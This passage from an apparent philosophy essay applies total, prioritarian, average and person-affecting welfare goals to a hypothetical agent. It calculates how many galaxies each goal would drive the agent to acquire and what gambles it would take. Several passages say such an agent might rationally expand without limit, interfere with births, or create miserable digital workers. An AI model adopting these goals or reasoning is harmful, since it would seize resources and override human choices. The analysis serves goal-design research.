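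For the same reason, a life at −1 does more harm than a life at +1 does good. With this f, they score −1.7 and +0.6. This weakens what Holtug calls the formidable prioritarian case for population growth, since some of the new lives will go badly. Suppose an agent aims to create people with welfare 0.69, the best level for this f, but some end up at −1. On the total view, creating them is worthwhile unless more than 41% end up at −1. On the prioritarian view with f(w) = 1 − e^(−w), the limit is 23%.

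This is the most useful of the replies because it would matter to an agent that could not guarantee good lives. An agent that could guarantee them would be little affected and would still prefer the larger, poorer population. Adler simply accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and notes that a growing number of philosophers do not consider it a fatal flaw.

### Giving everyone enough

The prioritarian goals discussed so far give some weight to every gain, however well off the recipient. Sufficientarians think what matters most is whether people have enough. The simplest version of their view adds up welfare but ignores any welfare a person has above a threshold. Tarsney and Thomas treat sufficientarian views as a special case of prioritarianism. The simplest version fits because a function that rises to a threshold and then stays flat is concave, though not strictly.

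With a fixed population, a threshold caps the agent's appetite. If a welfare of 4.6 is enough, each person needs 100 units, so the 8.2 billion people alive today need 820 billion, and further resources add no value. But if new lives count, the threshold has no effect in the model. The best plan is still to give each life 2.7 units, for a welfare of 1, so nobody reaches the threshold and value remains proportional to resources. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed maximising the number of people who have enough. An agent with that goal would create one person for every 100 units, so its value would also be proportional to resources.

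Roger Crisp's version gives absolute priority to people below the threshold and counts gains above it only to break ties. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, extend this to populations of different sizes and prove that the critical level for a new life cannot be below the threshold. If it were, creating someone just below the threshold could be an improvement, and absolute priority would rank that improvement above anything that happens higher up, including lifting the same person over the threshold.

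They avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the sadistic conclusion by setting the threshold at zero welfare and the critical level higher. But Francis points out that absolute priority makes it better to spare one person a pinprick that would push them just below zero than to spare trillions of people much greater harms that would leave them above it. And once nobody is below the threshold, an agent that adds up welfare above the critical level wants galaxies as much as before. With the threshold and the critical level both at 4.6, it would give each new person 272 units and create as many people as it could.

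### Counting only shortfalls

The one variant that is easy to satisfy counts only how far people fall below the threshold. Each shortfall lowers the agent's score, which reaches its maximum of zero once nobody is below the threshold. People at or above the threshold don't change the score, so the agent has no reason to create happy people.

Measures of poverty work this way, and Bossert and colleagues object that they cannot assess a whole distribution of welfare, since they ignore everyone above the poverty line. An agent with such a goal faces a more serious problem, because a new life can make the score worse but never better. If each child has even a one-in-a-billion chance of falling short, it is best to have no children. Holtug makes this objection to the asymmetry, the view that adding miserable people makes the world worse but adding happy people does not make it better. A shortfall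 goal with its threshold at zero welfare has the same implication. An agent with that goal would leave the galaxies alone, but it would also favour an end to births.

A prioritarian goal might also extend to other galaxies if there are badly-off beings in them. Parfit says that the priority view naturally has universal scope, so the urgency of helping people doesn't depend on whether they belong to the same community or know of each other's existence. The same reasoning applies to shortfalls in welfare. Larry Temkin, a critic of prioritarianism, imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if those inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe. Prioritarians disagree that this comparison matters, because they care only how badly off the inhabitants are, but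 they would agree that distance doesn't justify ignoring them.

How far the agent reaches would then depend on where such beings live. Suppose one accessible galaxy in a million contains a population the size of ours, with each member needing 100 units. The agent would have people to help in 20,000 galaxies and would need a total of about 16 quadrillion units. This need would stay the same even if the agent could acquire more. The agent might have to search all 20 billion galaxies to find these people, but searching a galaxy takes far fewer resources than using it up would provide.

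The agent could have a stronger reason to expand if other civilisations might settle empty galaxies and create people who fall short, since it could prevent this by getting there first. It could then expand as far as a total agent would, even though it had no use for the galaxies themselves.

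## Average welfare goals: indifferent to numbers, until distant populations are counted

Under a total or prioritarian goal, an agent can always add value by creating another good enough life. Under an average goal, two planets full of people at welfare 5 are no better than one, so an agent that counted only the people it could create would probably have little use for distant galaxies. But the average includes everyone who ever lives, and past animals and distant aliens may far outnumber the people the agent could create. In that case, the agent may have nearly as much reason to expand as one with a total goal.

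### Why take an average?

The best-known argument for average welfare goals comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose you must choose a society without knowing who in it you will be, and you have an equal chance of being each member. The value of your prospects is then the mean of everyone's welfare, as *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains. You would choose a society of ten billion people at welfare 4.6 over one of 4.7 trillion at 0.01, although the second has slightly more total welfare.

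This argument assumes that you will exist whichever society you choose. If instead you were equally likely to be any of ten trillion possible people, and never being born counted as zero, your expected welfare would be total welfare divided by ten trillion, which is slightly higher in the second society. So Harsanyi's device favours the average view only if we assume that possible people who are never born don't take part in the choice.

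Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, gives a more direct reason. A high average means that the population is flourishing, while a large total might mean only that a great many people have lives barely worth living. Grill thinks many of us don't care how many future people there are, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. Economists seem to think similarly, since according to *Utilitarianism* (2026) they almost always use averages to compare populations. Very few philosophers defend the average view.

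### One life with everything

In the model, N people who share R units of resources equally have an average welfare of ln(R/N), which is highest when N is 1. If nobody else counts, the best plan therefore puts all of them into one life. With 100 units, that is one person at welfare 4.6, whereas maximizing total welfare would mean creating 37 people at welfare 1. If the only people who ever lived were the 8.2 billion alive today, the agent would divide everything equally among them and create nobody.

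Critics object that a single very happy person cannot be better than a large population of people who are almost as happy. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* replies that humans are social animals and that castaways don't live well, so a very happy person living alone could not exist. That is true of humans, but an engineer might design a mind that was content alone. The reply also makes little difference to the appetite for resources. If a good life requires a community of 10,000 people, the best average is ln(R/10,000), which is only 9.2 points lower than the ln(R) for one person and grows just as slowly.

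Suppose a galaxy provides 10²¹ units of resources, or 1 unit for each of ten billion people around each of 100 billion stars. A single life would then have a welfare of 48 with one galaxy's resources and 72 with those of all 20 billion galaxies. If the agent already had one galaxy, it would accept up to a 33% chance of losing everything to try for the rest, compared with 99.999999995% under a total goal.

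Even that 33% depends on using a logarithmic curve. On the capped curve 1 − 1/r, one galaxy is enough to bring a life close to the maximum, so the agent would accept almost no risk. Unlike a total agent, it can use more galaxies only to improve the life it has already created.

### Averaging over lives or over moments

A familiar objection to average welfare goals is that an agent could raise the average by killing people who are less happy than most. The philosopher Wolff points out that the agent could repeat this until only a small group of ecstatically happy people remained. Whether the objection works depends on what the agent averages.

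*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) distinguishes six versions of the view, two of which matter most here. The first averages the total happiness in each life over all the lives ever lived. The second averages happiness over the people alive at each moment and adds up those averages over time. Suppose almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. Killing that person is an improvement under the second version, because it raises the average at every later moment, but it makes things worse under the first, because the victim's life still counts and now contains less happiness.

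The first version has a different problem. If past lives contained 100,000 units of welfare on average and future lives would contain 90,000, it implies that everyone should stop having children and let humanity die out. The second version avoids this because it adds up the averages over time, and extinction would replace high averages with zero.

Grill tries to combine the advantages of both by averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year and adding up the yearly averages. Killing people does not raise the sum, because a life counts in the year it began, and the distant past does not affect whether a new life is an improvement. But *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* shows that this version can favour a change that is worse for everybody. If two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third with welfare 11 in the next, the averages are 26 and 11, which add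 up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one point, the averages are 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

This objection seems decisive to me, and special relativity raises another. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two far-apart births came first, so there may be no fact about which aliens were born in the same year as us.

Summing each year's average welfare also changes the appetite for resources. In the model, if the agent can store resources and has as many years as it wants, it does best by creating one person a year with e (about 2.7) units each. Value is then R/e, the same as under a total goal. Extra resources go into making each life richer only if the agent runs out of years. From here on, "the average view" again means the average over all lives ever lived.

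### What a background population does to the average

A choice's background population is all the beings whose number and welfare the choice cannot change. Suppose it contains Z lives with average welfare c, and an agent adds n lives at welfare w. Total welfare goes from Zc to Zc + nw, and the number of lives goes from Z to Z + n. The average therefore changes by n(w − c)/(Z + n).

While n is much smaller than Z, the denominator hardly changes, so doubling n almost doubles the gain. When n is 1% of Z, the gain is about 1% of its maximum, w − c. The gain reaches half the maximum when n equals Z, and 90% when n is nine times Z. After that, adding more lives at the same welfare makes little difference.

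Tarsney and Thomas's first theorem generalizes this. With a large enough background population whose average welfare is c, the average view ranks any two additions the same way as a critical-level view with its critical level at c. The two views also agree, to any desired precision, about how much better one addition is than another. If the background average is zero, the average view therefore behaves like the total view.

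The size of the background population needed to change the average view's ranking depends on the options. With no background population, the average view ranked raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 above creating a trillion new people at 1.5. According to the theorem's formula, a background of about 3.4 billion lives at average welfare zero is enough to reverse this ranking. About 100 billion humans have already lived, so if their average welfare was near zero, the average view would rank creating the trillion people higher.

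The background average also determines whether expansion is an improvement. If that average is higher than the welfare of any life the agent could create, every new life lowers it and the agent should create nobody. If it is negative, creating people whose lives are not worth living can still raise the average. In the model, with a background average of −2 and few resources compared with the size of the background, the best plan is to create people at welfare −1, using about a third of a unit of resources for each, because spreading resources thinly creates more lives that are less bad than average.

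According to Tarsney and Thomas, if the background population consists mainly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anything. When the average is zero, the average view can imply that adding a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than adding a smaller one with excellent lives. As Budolfson and Spears point out, the average view therefore avoids only some instances of the Repugnant Conclusion.

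People who accept the average view could also be manipulated. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in Andromeda accepts the total view. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send us evidence of it, and we would then have to act like total utilitarians.

### How many others there are

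Fewer than ten billion humans are alive today, compared with at least 100 billion wild mammals. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year, which implies at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates, with 10¹³ alive at a time over 500 million years, gives 5 × 10²⁰.

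These estimates are deliberately low. Small animals usually live for much less than ten years. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* assumes one death per mammal and ten per vertebrate each year, which gives totals ten and a hundred times as large, respectively.

Aliens could outnumber all of them. The observable universe contains about 20 times as many galaxies as the accessible universe. Because astronomers have not detected any curvature in it, Tarsney and Thomas infer that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and so at least 154 times the size of the accessible part. If life arises independently in many places, more than 99% of it is probably beyond our reach. Tarsney and Thomas call this speculative and are much less confident in it than in their figures for animals.

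### What survival is worth

Tarsney and Thomas apply these estimates to the risk of human extinction. They assume that ten billion people are alive now at welfare 1, that the background population has an average welfare of zero, and that there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives at welfare 2. That many people would live if Earth supported ten billion at a time for another billion years. They then calculate how much of the present generation's welfare would be worth giving up per unit of reduction in the probability of catastrophe.

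| Background lives | Welfare worth giving up per unit of risk | Loss per person worth accepting to cut the risk by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 4,000 | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 20 million | 0.02 |

With no background population, the size of the future population hardly matters. If humanity survives, the average depends almost entirely on the 10¹⁷ future people rather than today's ten billion. If humanity dies out, today's people are the whole population, so lowering their average welfare lowers the overall average by the same amount. The agent therefore mainly compares the average welfare of today's people with that of the people who would come later.

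If humanity dies out, a background of 10¹³ lives dilutes the present generation's effect on the average, so sacrifices by that generation lower the average much less. The value of survival now depends on the size of the background, but still not on the size of the future population. With 10²⁰ background lives, the future population is comparatively small and its value is proportional to its size. Survival is then worth 20 million times the present generation's welfare, the same as on the total view, so everyone alive should give up 2% of their welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

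### How far an average agent would go

The average view agrees with the total view in the last row only if humanity stays on Earth. If the future could contain 10³¹ lives, the total view's figure would rise from 20 million to 2 × 10²¹, while the average view's figure, with the same 10²⁰ background lives, would level off at about 40 billion.

If all new lives have the same welfare, an average agent achieves half of the possible gain once it has created as many lives as the background contains. A planet that supports ten billion people for a billion years, each living for a century, produces 10¹⁷ lives. The agent would need about seven such planets if the background includes only past mammals, and about 5,000 if it includes all past vertebrates. Reaching 99% of the possible gain would take 99 times as many planets, or about 500,000 in the vertebrate case, which is still a tiny part of one galaxy.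 Digital minds would need even less space. On Bostrom's figures, the computers around a single star could run 20,000 times as many minds in a century as there have been vertebrates.

An agent that could also make lives better would have reason to go further. In the model, the agent chooses how many people to create and how much to give each. If the background average is zero, the best plan gives each new life a welfare of 1 + n/Z and raises the average by n/Z.

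| Resource units per background life | New lives per background life (and rise in the average) | Welfare of each new life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 million | 10.5 | 11.5 |

At first the agent behaves like a total agent. It creates many people at welfare 1, and its gains are nearly proportional to its resources. Once the new people are no longer a small number relative to the background population, the agent uses more resources on each life. Each hundredfold increase in resources then adds only a few points to the average.

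The gamble test can now include a background population. Losing everything leaves the average at zero. As before, a galaxy provides 10²¹ units. The last row assumes 10³³ aliens. That is roughly how many there would be if the universe were 154 times the size of the accessible part, and the rest of it were as densely populated as a total agent would make our part.

| Background | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
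|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% |
| Past mammals | 82% |
| Past vertebrates | 98% |
| 10³³ aliens | 99.999999995% |

Past animals make an average agent much bolder, but its appetite matches a total agent's only if there are enormous numbers of aliens.

### Why aliens must be certain

The last row also assumes that the agent knows the aliens exist. Suppose it is only 99% sure, and thinks there is a 1% chance that past vertebrates are the whole background. It can barely change the average if the aliens exist but can change it far more if they don't, so the 1% possibility dominates the expected value. Its answer to the gamble test therefore stays at about 98%.

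Tarsney and Thomas's result for uncertain choices requires that a large enough background population is certain to exist, which greatly limits how much speculative aliens can affect an agent's appetite for resources. Doubts about whether animals have welfare matter less. The accessible galaxies could support far more people than there have been animals on Earth, so the agent could raise the average substantially whether or not those animals counted.

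*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme case of this problem. Ava, an average utilitarian, thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she is the only being in existence. She can have one unit of welfare herself or give 1,000 units each to 1,000 others. If the world is real and contains 10¹⁸ beings, the generous option raises the average by 10⁻¹² and the selfish one by only 10⁻¹⁸. But if she is alone, the selfish option raises the average by 1, and the one-in-a-billion chance of this adds 10⁻⁹ to that option's expected value. The selfish option therefore has a thousand times the expected value of the generous one.

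One way to avoid this is to divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people. Ava would then be generous, and an average agent that was nearly sure the aliens existed would act almost as if it were certain. But this rule can favor a gamble that has the lower average in every outcome. Suppose the first gamble gives one person at welfare 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails. The second gives nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second has the higher average either way, but it scores 12 under the rule, while the first scores 19.

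### Giving animals less weight

Someone who dislikes these results could say that a mouse should count for less than a person, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one-fiftieth. Tarsney and Thomas count every past mammal as a mouse and find that this weight reduces the background population to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive today. They also object that unequal weights seem to conflict with the ideal of giving everyone's interests equal consideration.

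That reply works for choices that affect only people alive today, but it is weaker for choices about how many galaxies to settle. With a background population of 10¹³, ten billion people living on Earth for 100,000 years would achieve half of the possible gain from new lives at a given welfare level. If the background includes only the 100 billion past humans, the same ten billion people would need a thousand years. So the weight we give to animals makes a large difference to how far an agent that maximizes average welfare would expand, at least if there are no aliens.

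### Counting only those the agent can affect

An agent could also ignore everyone outside its causal future, the part of space and time that its actions could influence. This would remove the past and every unreachable galaxy from the average, so the agent would not have to guess how distant aliens live.

Tarsney and Thomas reply that maximising welfare is appealing because it makes the world better, and that it is hard to see why an agent should improve its own causal future if that makes the world as a whole worse. They also show that two agents with the same restricted goal can work against each other, even with perfect information about one another.

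Agent A acts first. It can create one person at welfare 0, who will die before agent B acts, or one at −1, who will live later and so fall within B's causal future. B can then create three people at welfare 5 or one person at 6. If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that person and chooses the one at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. If A creates the person at −1, B must include them in the average. Three people at 5 then give an average of 3.5, while one at 6 gives 2.5, so B creates the three.

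A counts everyone in both cases, so the first outcome averages 3 and the second 3.5. To influence B, A therefore creates someone whose life is not worth living. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for A and 5 for B. A single agent whose causal future shrinks over time could come into conflict with its later self in the same way, though it might avoid this by committing to a plan.

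Tarsney and Thomas add that a large background would remain even with the restriction. Most human choices hardly affect how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century, and at least 10¹⁴ vertebrates will live in that time. But an agent able to settle galaxies could probably affect those animals too. Even if it left them alone, a population of ten billion people sustained for a million years would match their number. The restriction therefore limits an average agent's reach, but it also creates conflicts like the one between A and B.

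### Between the average and the total

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the intuition that adding people matters more when few people exist. Variable-value views capture this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

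A simple example multiplies the average by N/(N + K), where N is the number of people and K is a constant. With nobody in the background, n people at welfare w are worth nw/(K + n), which is also their value on the average view when they are added to K background lives at welfare zero. K therefore acts like an imaginary background population. If a designer sets K at a billion, the agent has the same appetite for resources as an agent with an average welfare goal and a billion background lives at welfare zero. If there are also Z real background lives at welfare zero, the effective background is K + Z lives.

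Tarsney and Thomas's second theorem extends their result to variable-value views in general. With a large enough background population, these views also rank additions like a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare. But no single background size is large enough for every such view, because the view's function of population size may take arbitrarily long to level off.

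We have limited freedom in choosing this function. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) combine a very weak version of the idea that adding a good life makes things better with plausible assumptions about how many people live across history and how well off they are. They find that two leading variable-value views must then be nearly the same as the total view. In the simple example, suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average welfare of 10, and we want adding someone at welfare 1 to count as an improvement. Then K must be greater than 900 billion, so the value of new lives will not level off until there have been around a trillion lives.

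## Person-affecting goals: which people count

Total, prioritarian and average goals can all give an agent reason to create people, and therefore to acquire the resources those people would need. Person-affecting goals start from the intuition that this is a mistake. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." An agent with such a goal tries to benefit a particular set of people, and its appetite for resources depends on who is in that set and whether the set can grow.

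Thornley shows that the intuition matters in practice in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, which compares two donations of $4,500. The first would save a child from malaria, who would then live another 70 good years. The second would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means 10¹⁷ future lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years in expectation, ten times as many as the first. A natural reply is that the child already exists, while nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

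Public policy seems to follow the same intuition. Broome points out that the descendants of people saved by safer roads will eventually have far more welfare in total than the people saved. Yet nobody counts the descendants when deciding what a safer road is worth. Broome argued against the intuition for almost fifteen years and admits that he still feels it strongly.

### Why happiness might need an owner

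Frick (2014) gives the best-known defence of the intuition in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. He argues that we have reason to make a person's life go well only if that person exists, just as we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make more promises merely so that we can keep them.

Suppose you could have created Sara, who would have been happy, but you did not. Frick denies that her not being happy is any cause for regret. In his view, her happiness would matter only because she matters, and she would matter only because of properties she has, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends. If she never exists, she has no properties. The comparison with promises also implies that we should not create a person whose life we cannot make worth living, just as we should not make a promise we cannot keep.

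This would greatly change an agent's appetite for resources. Frick observes that if justice were something to promote, its claims would be limitless, because we could always create more people and treat them justly. Likewise, an agent that treats welfare as something to promote could always create more people and make them well off. An agent whose reasons to improve people's welfare depend on those people existing would have nothing left to do once everyone who exists is as well off as possible.

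Critics think Frick's defence assumes what it sets out to prove. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier attempts but argue that it relies on a further asymmetry that Frick leaves unexplained. One can also agree that happiness matters only because people matter and still think that we benefit people by creating them. Frick rejects this view, but his comparison with promises does not refute it. The comparison shows that some reasons depend on somebody's existing, but reasons to benefit people may not be among them.

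### Three ways to draw up the list

Presentism, the narrowest person-affecting view, counts only the people alive now. An agent with this goal would not create happy people for their own sake, but it could still create miserable ones. If billions of suffering digital minds could do useful work for the 8.2 billion people alive today, the agent would have no reason not to create them.

Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever the agent does. There will presumably be people in the year 3000 under almost any plan, but they will be different people under different plans, so necessitarians do not count them. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, and small changes in when people meet and conceive are enough to alter that. In an example from Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, a carbon policy makes each of today's 8 billion people slightly worse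 off and greatly raises the level of welfare among the trillions who live two centuries from now or later. Those trillions would never have existed without the policy, so it has not made any of them better off.

This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, concludes that in one sense we are powerless to help people in the far future, because we can only replace one set of them with another. Bostrom adds that unborn children already conceived are an exception. On Earth, then, necessitarianism counts hardly any more people than presentism does.

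The two lists differ more for people who are far away in space. If there are aliens a billion light years away, those alive now will probably be dead before a spacecraft can reach them, so a presentist agent has little reason to send one. A necessitarian agent would count the aliens living there when the spacecraft arrives, because they will exist whatever anyone on Earth does, and it might travel a very long way to help them.

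Many people think the non-identity problem is a reason to revise which people count. Suppose a woman can conceive a moderately happy child now or, without making herself worse off, a different, much happier child later. Frick says almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait, yet neither a presentist nor a necessitarian goal gives her one. "Wide" person-affecting views do, by pairing up different people across outcomes so that the later child counts as a better-off counterpart of the earlier one. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham develops a view of this kind, which he argues also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

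The repair increases the number of people the goal counts. If at least a trillion people will live in the future under every plan, a wide goal that pairs as many of them as possible across plans has a trillion future beneficiaries, even though no individual exists in every plan. The agent then has reason to acquire resources for all of them.

The remaining option, actualism, counts only the people who will in fact exist. Who counts then depends on what the agent chooses. Suppose it must create either Jo, who will suffer for 25 years, or Kim, who will suffer for 50. Only the person it creates will count, so whichever one it creates, it should have created the other.

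Actualism can even require an agent to create happy people, as *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025) shows. Wilma has a welfare of 10 if she stays childless. If she has a child, she will have 12, but the child will have a genetic disease and a welfare of −1. An expensive cure would leave Wilma with 2 and the child with 10. If she stays childless, only she counts, and having the sick child would have been better for her. If she has the sick child, both count, and the cure would have given them a higher total. So she avoids wrongdoing only by having the child and paying for the cure, although she would be much better off childless. An agent would be in Wilma's position if its beneficiaries could profit from a workforce of miserable minds.

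In the model, an actualist goal also does not determine how many people to create. Suppose ten people exist and the agent has 100 units. If it divides them among the ten, each has welfare 2.3, and no other plan would be better for those ten. If it creates 27 more people and divides the units among all 37, each has welfare 1, and no other plan has a higher total for those 37. The agent could defend either plan after carrying it out. The first plan leads to an appetite for resources like that of a goal with ten beneficiaries, and the second to one like that of a total goal.

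### Fixed lists and rolling lists

A designer who tells an agent to benefit "existing people" must also say when the agent should check who exists. If it checks once, when it starts work, the list of people who count is fixed. If it checks before each decision, the list is rolling and includes everyone born in the meantime.

A rolling list fits some of the reasoning behind person-affecting views better. The philosopher David Heyd holds that only the generation making a decision about population has moral standing in that decision, but he accepts that the people this generation creates have the same moral status once they exist. It would be strange for an agent to ignore a ten-year-old's welfare because she was born after it started work.

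But a rolling list can make an agent's demand for resources grow without limit, even if the agent sees no value in creating people. Suppose the agent wants to give each beneficiary 100 units, and the population grows by 1% a year from 8.2 billion. If each galaxy provides 10²¹ units, the population would need one galaxy after about 2,100 years and all 20 billion accessible galaxies after about 4,500. No spacecraft could cross even the Milky Way in that time, so the agent would always be short of resources and have reason to expand faster.

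Digital minds could multiply far faster than 1% a year. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. As the digital minds multiplied, each payment would shrink until it was too small to keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom describe the resulting claims as effectively insatiable, and point out that once such minds exist, person-affecting principles no longer give a reason to ignore them.

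An agent that can foresee this has a motive to interfere with births. If ten people share 100 units, each has welfare 2.3. If ten more are born and join the list, each person gets 5 units and has welfare 1.6. The births make the original ten worse off, so an agent serving them would have reason to prevent the births or to freeze its list beforehand. After the births, the same agent would serve all twenty. Shulman and Bostrom suggest milder ways to limit claims, such as requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs.

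Fixing the list of beneficiaries does not entirely solve the problem if they can copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. In the model, a person with 100 units of resources has welfare 4.6, but 37 copies sharing those units have a total welfare of 36.8. If every copy counts as a beneficiary, the agent should make as many as it can support at welfare 1, so even with a fixed list of 8.2 billion people it has the same appetite for resources as under the total view.

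Thornley uses cases in which one person splits into several to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems they were meant to avoid or are not very person-affecting. A designer could refuse to count copies, but would then have to explain why a copy that thinks and feels exactly like the original has no claim. A fixed list of people therefore limits an agent's appetite for resources only if it comes with a rule about copies.

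### When only misery counts

Few people want an agent to be neutral about creating miserable people. Most defenders of Narveson's slogan accept the asymmetry that Holtug criticises. When deciding whether to create people, they count only the lives that would be miserable.

A common explanation is that a miserable person can complain about being created, while a happy person who is never created cannot complain. Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, argues that this explanation is hard to turn into a complete theory. Suppose an agent can create Amy alone at welfare 1, Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. Joe Horton's recent theory permits creating Amy at 1 but forbids creating both at 49, because Bobby could object that he could have had 100. Yet creating both is much better for Amy and gives Bobby a life as good as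 hers. An agent with vast resources would meet such cases constantly, since it could nearly always have made some newly created person better off.

The asymmetry can give an agent reason to expand. The philosopher Aaron explains it by saying that there are moral reasons to prevent what is bad but none to promote what is good, and reasons to prevent what is bad also apply beyond our galaxy. If other civilisations, or evolution on other planets, would otherwise produce miserable lives, an asymmetric goal gives an agent the same motive to get there first as a goal that counts only shortfalls. A presentist goal gives no such motive, because those lives have not begun.

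The agent would still have little reason to populate the galaxies it reached. As with a shortfall goal, even a tiny risk of miserable lives would rule out creating happy ones. The agent would do better to send machines without minds to keep watch. So the asymmetry can give the agent reason to reach very many galaxies while leaving nearly all their matter unused, provided it can prevent misery with little matter or energy.

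Versions of the asymmetry differ on whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. The views called "very hard" in Thornley's fission paper never permit creating happy people if it means creating any miserable ones or harming anyone who exists anyway. "Hard" views allow it when the happy lives are good enough to outweigh the miserable ones, and "soft" views also allow some harm to those who exist anyway. These permissions would not make an agent expand, but they would not stop one that had another reason to.

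Some versions go further and require the agent to ensure that the future contains more happiness than misery. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a view may attach great importance to creating happy minds to offset misery elsewhere. In the model, the way to offset one point of misery that uses the fewest resources is to create a person at welfare 1, which takes 2.7 units. If a trillion people will have welfare −1 and the agent cannot prevent it, the agent needs 2.7 trillion units, and after that it has no further reason to create anyone. The more misery the agent expects, the more resources it wants, so a pessimistic agent could want nearly as much as a total agent.

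### A person-affecting route to the Repugnant Conclusion

Adler defends a goal that is strictly person-affecting, since it ranks outcomes only by people's gains and losses, but it lacks this restraint. The difference comes from the premise that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Adler assumes that for each person some level of welfare is exactly as good as never existing, and he assigns that level, zero, to the person in every outcome where they do not exist. Someone who would be happy therefore gains by being created and has a claim to the outcome in which they exist.

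The Repugnant Conclusion then follows much as it did from Schmidt's premises, by adding people and sharing welfare equally. If 4.69 trillion people at welfare zero are added to ten billion at 4.6, nobody gains or loses on Adler's premise, so the new outcome is equally good. Equal sharing, which prioritarians count as an improvement, gives everyone about 0.0098, and raising them all to 0.01 is better still. Under Adler's goal it also doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, so any other 4.7 trillion people at 0.01 would be just as good, and therefore better than the original ten billion.

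The argument also works if equalising transfers are merely neutral, as they are on the total view. But it requires welfare to be measurable on a single scale. If no amount of pleasure could make up for a loss of knowledge, for example, the conclusion might not follow.

Many philosophers reject the premise about non-existence. If existing is better for Sara than not existing, it seems that not existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

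Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug developed an answer that Adler finds persuasive but accepts only provisionally, because the underlying metaphysics is difficult. On this view, the claim that existing is better for Sara requires only that, if she exists, existing is better for her than not existing. It doesn't require any claim about how things would be for her if she did not exist.

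Adler also argues that denying the premise has worse results. Suppose one world is full of people with wonderful lives, and another has the same number of entirely different people, all with terrible lives. Nobody exists in both, so if existence and non-existence cannot be compared, nobody is better off in either. A goal based only on gains and losses then cannot rank the wonderful world above the terrible one. He considers this too counterintuitive to believe.

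Those who deny the premise can reply that a life may be good or bad for the person living it without being better or worse than non-existence. Jeff McMahan takes this position, and Frick draws on it. This view lets them condemn the terrible world, but it requires looking beyond gains and losses, which Adler's goal was supposed to avoid. They must also explain why a bad life counts against creating someone when a good life does not count in favour.

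Accepting the premise makes the asymmetry harder to defend. Thornley points out that if existing is better for a happy person than not existing, then an agent that chooses not to create that person, when creating them would make no one worse off, passes over an option that is better for somebody. That looks wrong, unless we count only what is better for people who exist in the outcome the agent chose. Adler's goal has no such restriction, so an agent with that goal would want resources to create people. In the model, its demand would be proportional to the resources available, as on the total and prioritarian views. A designer therefore can't infer much about a goal's appetite for resources from the label "person-affecting" without knowing whether the goal compares existence with non-existence.

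### What 8.2 billion people would ask for

The simplest restrained version counts only a fixed group, the people alive now, and adds up their welfare. With n people and R units of resource, the best plan in the model is again an equal split, which has a value of n ln(R/n).

Each of the 8.2 billion people has a welfare of 25.5 if the agent has one galaxy and 49.2 if it has all 20 billion. Doubling the agent's resources adds 0.69 to each person's welfare, whether it starts with one galaxy or ten billion. In the gamble test, the agent would risk its one galaxy to gain all the others if the chance of losing everything were at most 48%. The table compares these results with those for a list of one person and for a rolling list that grows by 1% a year.

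| List | Beneficiaries | Welfare of each, one galaxy | Welfare of each, all galaxies | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 48.4 | 72.1 | 33% |
| Everyone alive now | 8.2 billion | 25.5 | 49.2 | 48% |
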